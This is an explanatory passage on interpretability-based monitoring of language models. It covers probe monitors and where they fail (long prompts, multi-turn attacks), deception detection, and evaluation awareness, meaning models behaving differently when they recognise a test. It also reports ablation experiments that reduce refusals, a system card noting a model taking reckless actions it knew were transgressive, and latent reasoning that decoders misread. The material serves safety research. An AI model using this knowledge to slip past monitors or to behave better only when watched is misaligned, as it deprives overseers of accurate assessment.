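The first probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all the tokens. The long prompts surround a request with computer code, and the ordinary ones had a mean length of more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt of that length, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of the average. The second probe avoids this dilution by using the highest running average, but a long prompt has more chances to score high by accident, which is why the probe flagged so many ordinary long prompts.

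The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It handled long prompts nearly as well as a probe trained on them with 22 times as much computation. But it missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, and no monitor was best on every kind of input.

The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than a language model. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash only for the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either monitor alone, although the error bars are wide. Google DeepMind has since used these findings in deploying probes in the public versions of Gemini.

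Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built a similar system to stop people from getting help with weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a linear probe to screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. The system used over 40 times less computation than having one large classifier read everything, and 8 times less than a two-stage system without probes.

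These systems depend on the correlation lasting, whether or not anyone has shown that the model itself uses what the probe detects. A readout may stop being valid if developers train a model against it.

### The shortage of labelled deception

Measuring error rates requires labelled examples, which are harder to get for deception than for cyberattacks. An expert can often tell from a prompt whether someone wants help with an attack. Whether a model's false answer is a lie or a mistake depends on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to do, and neither may be clear from the text.

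Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They consider several workarounds and find them useful but insufficient. A deception probe can therefore score well on a test set while its error rate on real deception remains unknown.

One experiment in *Rift* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a probe's score. It used honest and false answers from a small Qwen model about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on lies about one subject separated lies from honest answers perfectly in the other two. The model may represent deception the same way across subjects, but the lies also shared a template, which the probe may have detected instead. A stricter test would train the probe on one form of lie and test it on another.

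### Internal readouts in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a new model. Several of Anthropic's 2026 cards use internal readouts, partly to check whether the company can trust its behavioural tests. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), for example, includes its analyses of model internals in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is.

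The main worry is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness. The model does not always put this awareness into words, so reading its written reasoning would miss some of it.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, Anthropic tried attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It also intervened on the model to test the readout for evaluation awareness. According to a passage from the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, inhibiting the model's representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, but changed the results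 of other evaluations little.

Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real life. The intervention shows that suppressing these representations changes behaviour, but not which interpretation is correct.

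In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also measures unverbalised evaluation awareness and inhibits its internal representations. Anthropic read sparse autoencoder features from this model too, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, reports that Anthropic used gradient attributions to identify the causally important features. Confirming their importance would take steering or ablation.

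The June card goes further, stating that interpretability analyses indicate that when Mythos 5 takes certain reckless or destructive actions, it is aware that they are transgressive. To show that this awareness influences the model's actions, a researcher would have to suppress or strengthen the corresponding features and see whether the actions changed.

### Neurons that accompany remarks about being tested

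Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They gave harmful requests to QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and to several versions of another, OLMo 3. A language model then marked the sentences where these models wrote in their reasoning that the request was probably a test. For each MLP neuron, the researchers measured the difference between its average activation on those sentences and on the rest of the same texts, relative to how much its activation varied. They selected the neurons with the largest differences, using only correlation.

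They then ablated the selected neurons by fixing each at its average for the rest of the text. Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and the set of requests, to at most 1.4%. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

Selecting by correlation worked much better here than for literary style or language-specific neurons. Comparing sentences within the same text probably helped, because it kept the prompt and topic the same.

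But QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests after the ablation, perhaps because it had been refusing them in the belief that it was being tested. Feng and colleagues looked at questions on which the model did not mention a test either with or without the ablation. Fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate on these from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% for random neurons, so the loss of remarks about testing can't explain this drop.

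The weights suggested another explanation, because many of the selected neurons write partly along a direction in the residual stream associated with refusal. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation while leaving each MLP layer's output along that direction unchanged. The model still rarely mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals returned.

They estimate that the missing remarks account for 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, and the writing along the refusal direction for 48% to 57%. The remaining 39% to 47% could come from a loss of unspoken evaluation awareness or from other internal changes. The evidence about unspoken awareness is weak. They measured it with a probe before the model had started reasoning. The probe's score fell by 1.98 when they fixed 30,000 selected neurons, but it also fell by 1.07 when they fixed random ones.

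The label "evaluation awareness" therefore predicted one effect of ablating these neurons but not another. The Opus 4.6 experiment may have the same problem, since inhibiting evaluation awareness could also have weakened the model's refusals directly. A smaller intervention can reduce the side effect. Fixing only 1,000 neurons in QwQ-32B made remarks about testing much rarer on one set of requests, while the refusal rate stayed close to normal.

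### Side effects of repairs

Side effects like this matter most when someone wants to change a model permanently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether circuits found with gradient methods are specific to one task, using six tasks and five models. Ablating a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers usually did more damage than ablating random components of the same kinds. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits when the circuits were found with integrated gradients, and by 5.4 points more when they were found with relevance patching. Removing such a circuit to eliminate one behaviour would probably damage many others.

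Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific. Ablating the neurons shared across a task's examples clearly hurt performance on that task, but these neurons typically made up less than 5% of the high-scoring neurons on any one example. Removing a fixed list of neurons would therefore leave most of each example's high-scoring neurons in place.

The result also depended heavily on the choice of method. The two gradient methods' scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of their components, while two circuits found with integrated gradients for different tasks shared 56%. Either method's scores alone therefore give little reason to trust a choice of which components to repair.

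Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edits to a model's knowledge can revert when the prompt is paraphrased, so even a successful repair may not hold. Tests of a repair should include reworded prompts and unrelated tasks as well as the behaviour it targets.

### Readable thoughts that barely affect the answer

Overseers can read the reasoning that most models write down, but some experimental models do part of their reasoning without words. During that part, these latent reasoning models feed an internal vector, called a latent thought, back in as the next input instead of a token. Researchers have tried to decode these vectors and found patterns that look like reasoning.

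Coconut, one such model, solves puzzles by following links between items. Its decoded thoughts resembled a breadth-first search, which considers several branches at once before settling on one. The thoughts of another model, CODI, appeared to contain the intermediate results of arithmetic problems.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Coconut and CODI from GPT-2 small, along with a control that fills the extra thought positions with fixed learned tokens instead of feeding its own vectors back in. The control showed the same search pattern as Coconut, and its decoded tokens matched the correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. So these patterns are not evidence that feeding thoughts back produces a search or a scratchpad.

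They also removed the thoughts during testing and measured accuracy:

| Model | Link puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered training order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut hardly needed its thoughts for the link puzzles, even though the thoughts looked like a search. The thoughts may normally carry the answer, with the model solving the puzzle from the prompt only when they are missing. So Aswal and colleagues also copied the thoughts from one puzzle into a run on another. If the thoughts had carried the answer, the output should have moved towards the first puzzle's answer, but it didn't. On arithmetic, copying all of Coconut's thoughts had a strong effect.

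On the link puzzles, Coconut's thoughts can influence its answers, but at their normal size they barely do. Amplifying the thoughts many times over, along the directions to which the model's error is most sensitive, changed some answers, and did so more often than amplifying them along random directions. The experiments used small models with six thoughts per problem, and larger models may rely on their thoughts more. Still, a monitor that decoded Coconut's thoughts on these puzzles would have produced a plausible account of reasoning that the model did not need.

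### Checking scores against a sample of patches

Patching everything is impractical at the level of single neurons, though it would be safest. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* are small by current standards, yet they have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token, so the model with the most neurons has 3.5 billion activations on a 10,000-token prompt. At 100 patched runs per second, testing each activation once would take more than a year for that prompt alone.

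A researcher can instead find out how far to trust inexpensive scores by patching some of the components:

1. Decide which prompts, output measure and replacement values the claim is about, and how large an effect counts as important.
2. Score every component with a gradient method, using the same replacement values.
3. Patch all the top-ranked components. Those with little effect are false alarms.
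4. Patch a random sample of the remaining components. Those with a large effect are misses.
5. Scale the misses up to estimate how many important components the scores have overlooked.
6. Repeat the check when the inputs or the model change.

Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons, and a neuron counts as important if patching it at every token changes the logit difference by at least 0.1 on average over 50 prompts.

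| Group | Neurons | Patched | Important among those patched | Estimated total important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 500 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| The rest | 99,500 | 2,000 | 4 | 199 |

One in five of the top-ranked neurons is a false alarm. The four misses are 0.2% of the sample. At that rate, about 199 of the other 99,500 neurons are important, so the top of the ranking probably leaves out about a third of the estimated 599 important neurons. Patching only the top-ranked neurons, as researchers often do to confirm a result, would not have revealed these misses.

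The estimate is rough because it depends on only four neurons. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 54 to 510 overlooked neurons, or 12% to 56% of all the important ones. Even if the sample had contained no misses, there could still be about 150 among the neurons that weren't sampled. Sampling more heavily from just below the cutoff, where misses are more likely, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling would usually narrow the range.

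The whole check takes 125,000 patched runs, compared with 5 million for patching every neuron on every prompt. It tests neurons one at a time, so it can miss neurons that compensate for each other. To look for these, the researcher could ablate random groups of low-ranked neurons and see whether any group has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' individual effects.

Now suppose users start writing in another language, and a new sample of 2,000 low-ranked neurons contains 20 important ones. The estimated number of overlooked neurons rises to 995. Even if all 400 original neurons still matter, the shortlist now contains less than a third of the important ones. Such changes can be sharp. In the Gemini results, the attention probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in long ones.

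The same approach works for monitors if people review conversations instead of patching neurons, but misses may be too rare to find by random sampling. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor misses a tenth of the harmful ones, only about one unflagged conversation in 100,000 is a miss. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would probably contain no misses. Developers therefore have to construct test attacks, as Google DeepMind did, and the error rates they measure apply to real attacks only to the extent that the test attacks resemble them.

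### Proxy tasks or identifiability

Researchers disagree about whether passing tests like these is enough. Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that Nanda and colleagues put forward in 2025. It holds that researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge methods by their results on them. For example, someone who wants to detect deception in future models might test methods on a current model trained to keep a secret.

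Pragmatists have a good argument against judging methods by internal measures, because an autoencoder can score well on them without finding the features the model uses. The Gemini probes also support the pragmatic view. Their developers measured each probe's cost and how many attacks it caught, so they could choose a useful monitor without knowing which features it relied on.

Joshi and colleagues reply with the objection described earlier, that a proxy must rule out explanations that would fail on the real goal. They point to evidence that probes built on sparse autoencoder features fail when the inputs change. They attribute this to the training data rather than the autoencoders, because the data did not determine which features should carry over to new inputs. With an identifiability result, researchers would know what the data must contain, such as honest texts that are not also formal,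 and could check for gaps before deploying the probe.

For warnings, the pragmatic view seems right whenever developers can produce and label examples of the conditions they care about. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes, found that they failed on long prompts, and largely fixed the problem by changing how a probe combines its scores. They needed long attacks with known labels to do this, but did not have to identify any feature.

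Nobody has such examples for a future model that deceives its developers. A probe could succeed on every available proxy by detecting a template, as the one in *Rift* may have done, and the objection from Joshi and colleagues would then be serious. But identifiability theory cannot yet replace the missing tests. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether the theory can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will carry over to.
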